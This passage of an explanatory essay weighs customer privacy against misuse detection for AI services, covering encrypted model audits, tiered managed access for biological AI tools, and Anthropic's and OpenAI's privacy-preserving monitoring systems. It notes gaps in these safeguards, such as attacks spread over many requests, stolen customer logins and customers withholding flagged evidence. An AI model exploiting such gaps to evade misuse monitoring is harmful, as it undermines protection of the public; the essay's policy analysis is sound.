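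The parties could instead decrypt only a test result and keep the objective encrypted. *FHE for Open Model Audits* (2024), a blog post by a self-described beginner in FHE, sketches such a scheme for AI models. An evaluator encrypts the test questions, the model's answers stay encrypted, and the computer calculates the score without decrypting them. The evaluator and the model's owner then decrypt only the score, so the evaluator never learns which questions the model got wrong. According to the post, the scheme isn't practical, since every dataset would need its own scoring program and every model a new key. The post also proposes that a regulator approve the test data, because model owners may not trust the evaluators.

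A vendor could use the same idea to look for misuse. The cloud would run a small detector on the encrypted data, and the vendor and the customer would jointly decrypt its yes-or-no answer. HEIR's fraud detector took two seconds, so encrypted detectors can be fast enough for this. A customer with something to hide could refuse to help decrypt the answer, but the vendor could end the service in response.

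### Checking the customer instead

A vendor that can't inspect the function can still find out who is using its service. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter and Butchello (2026) set out a system for doing this for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit. It covers AI tools that make biological predictions or designs, some of which could help somebody engineer a dangerous pathogen. The framework sorts tools into four risk levels and distinguishes users who download the whole model from those who only send requests to the developer's servers through an API (programming interface).

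| Risk of misuse | Who may download the full model | Who may use it through a supervised API |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| Low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| Medium | Legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| High | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs the tool | Legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

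For most users, a working institutional email address and a plausible affiliation would be enough. Users who need to show a reason might also have to join a video call or present official identification, and show a link to the scientific community, such as published papers. For a specific project, the developer would check grant documents or contact a colleague.

Above the lowest risk level, API users face lighter checks because the developer can supervise them by screening their requests for signs of danger, and because they can't remove the model's safeguards. Encryption prevents most of this supervision, so by the framework's logic, a vendor whose API accepts only ciphertexts should probably apply the stricter rules in the middle column.

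These checks depend on trusting the people who pass them, so they don't catch a qualified scientist with bad intentions or a thief using a scientist's account. They also favour people at well-known institutions, and several of the experts Carter and Butchello interviewed worried about researchers in poorer countries. Small laboratories may lack the staff to carry out the checks. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* adds that governments may be able to recreate the data and models themselves, in which case a vendor's rules wouldn't stop them.

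### How OpenAI and Anthropic look for misuse

The large AI companies face the same conflict, since business customers want their prompts kept private. In June 2026, Anthropic began keeping all prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular but considered it essential for detecting sophisticated attacks spread over many requests.

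OpenAI took a different approach in August with Private Safety Processing, which is meant to detect misuse by business customers without giving OpenAI's staff access to their prompts and answers. A program examines a customer's related requests together. If it finds a problem, the customer gets the full alert, and OpenAI learns only the type and severity of the activity. The records stay on the customer's systems, or on OpenAI's under a key that the customer controls. The customer can give OpenAI the content, for instance to appeal a suspension. The one exception is that OpenAI keeps images for manual review if its systems flag them as possible child sexual abuse material, because the law requires it to report such material.

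Anthropic soon moved in the same direction. A day after OpenAI's announcement, Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, wrote that the company had been working with more than 100 customers on automated monitoring of data that stays in the customers' own infrastructure, according to The Stack's *New Anthropic safety system will let customers keep control of data*. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* explains that Anthropic then dropped the 30-day retention rule for its Fable 5.1 model, and eligible customers could use it without any retention until the new system was ready. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, according to 凤凰网, but customers pay their own cloud provider for storage.

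In both systems, an automated program reads the prompts unencrypted in place of a human, and the design limits what the program may report. Customers have to trust that it reports no more than the company promises. The companies give up some ability to investigate. If an alert concerns a customer who is planning an attack, that customer holds the evidence and can decline to share it. OpenAI can still cut off the account, but it has to decide based on a category and a severity rating.

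### Should a provider be able to look?

The case for letting a vendor read requests is strongest when each request is harmless by itself. Aleah Houze, who heads product policy at OpenAI, gave Axios the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Either question could come from an honest security engineer, and only the combination is suspicious. Anthropic also reported attacks by people who had stolen a business customer's login details, and said these attacks were hard to detect without monitoring traffic. Identity checks don't stop them, because the account belongs to a legitimate customer.

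Opponents argue that a provider able to read customers' data will eventually leak it, suffer a breach or be ordered to hand it over. They can point out that this year Microsoft gave the FBI recovery keys because it had them, and that intruders at NEAR AI could have watched customers' requests. OpenAI also fought an order it considered an overreach and said it wanted to prevent similar ones, according to *private ai clouds are the future of inference*.

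Some critics object even to automated monitoring. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* warned that monitoring that preserves privacy could easily become monitoring that destroys it, and that governments would make that change. The objection is serious because a software update is enough to make a monitor for cyberattacks search for something else. Attestation would make the update visible to customers who check, but a government might order companies to accept the update anyway. A reply in the same discussion pointed out that most people already tell AI companies a great deal about themselves, with much weaker protection than an enclave would give them.

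In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali argues that the same technology can support both safety and privacy, and that safety does not require broad access to users' data. Tetali works for OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in that view, but Anthropic's change of course partly supports it. Both companies now accept that a program can do most of the inspection. They have not settled who decides what the program looks for, or what happens when a customer disputes or ignores an alert.

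The vendor has little reason to inspect the sugar plant's objective. The manufacturer can test the objective on a few familiar settings before encrypting it, which would expose a wrong sign at once. It can also program the plant's controller to reject any recommended setting outside the range from 0 to 6. A faulty objective might then spoil some sugar, but it couldn't push the tanks beyond their limits.

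A similar check is possible for dangerous molecules, because somebody has to make them before they can hurt anyone. Urbina and colleagues complained in 2022 that many companies synthesise chemicals to order with few if any checks. Companies that make DNA to order check more. Carter and Butchello report that when an order resembles part of a pathogen or a toxin, these companies often ask for proof that the customer's institution is legitimate and for its biosafety officer's signature. They can see what they are asked to make, even if nobody could read the objective that produced the design.
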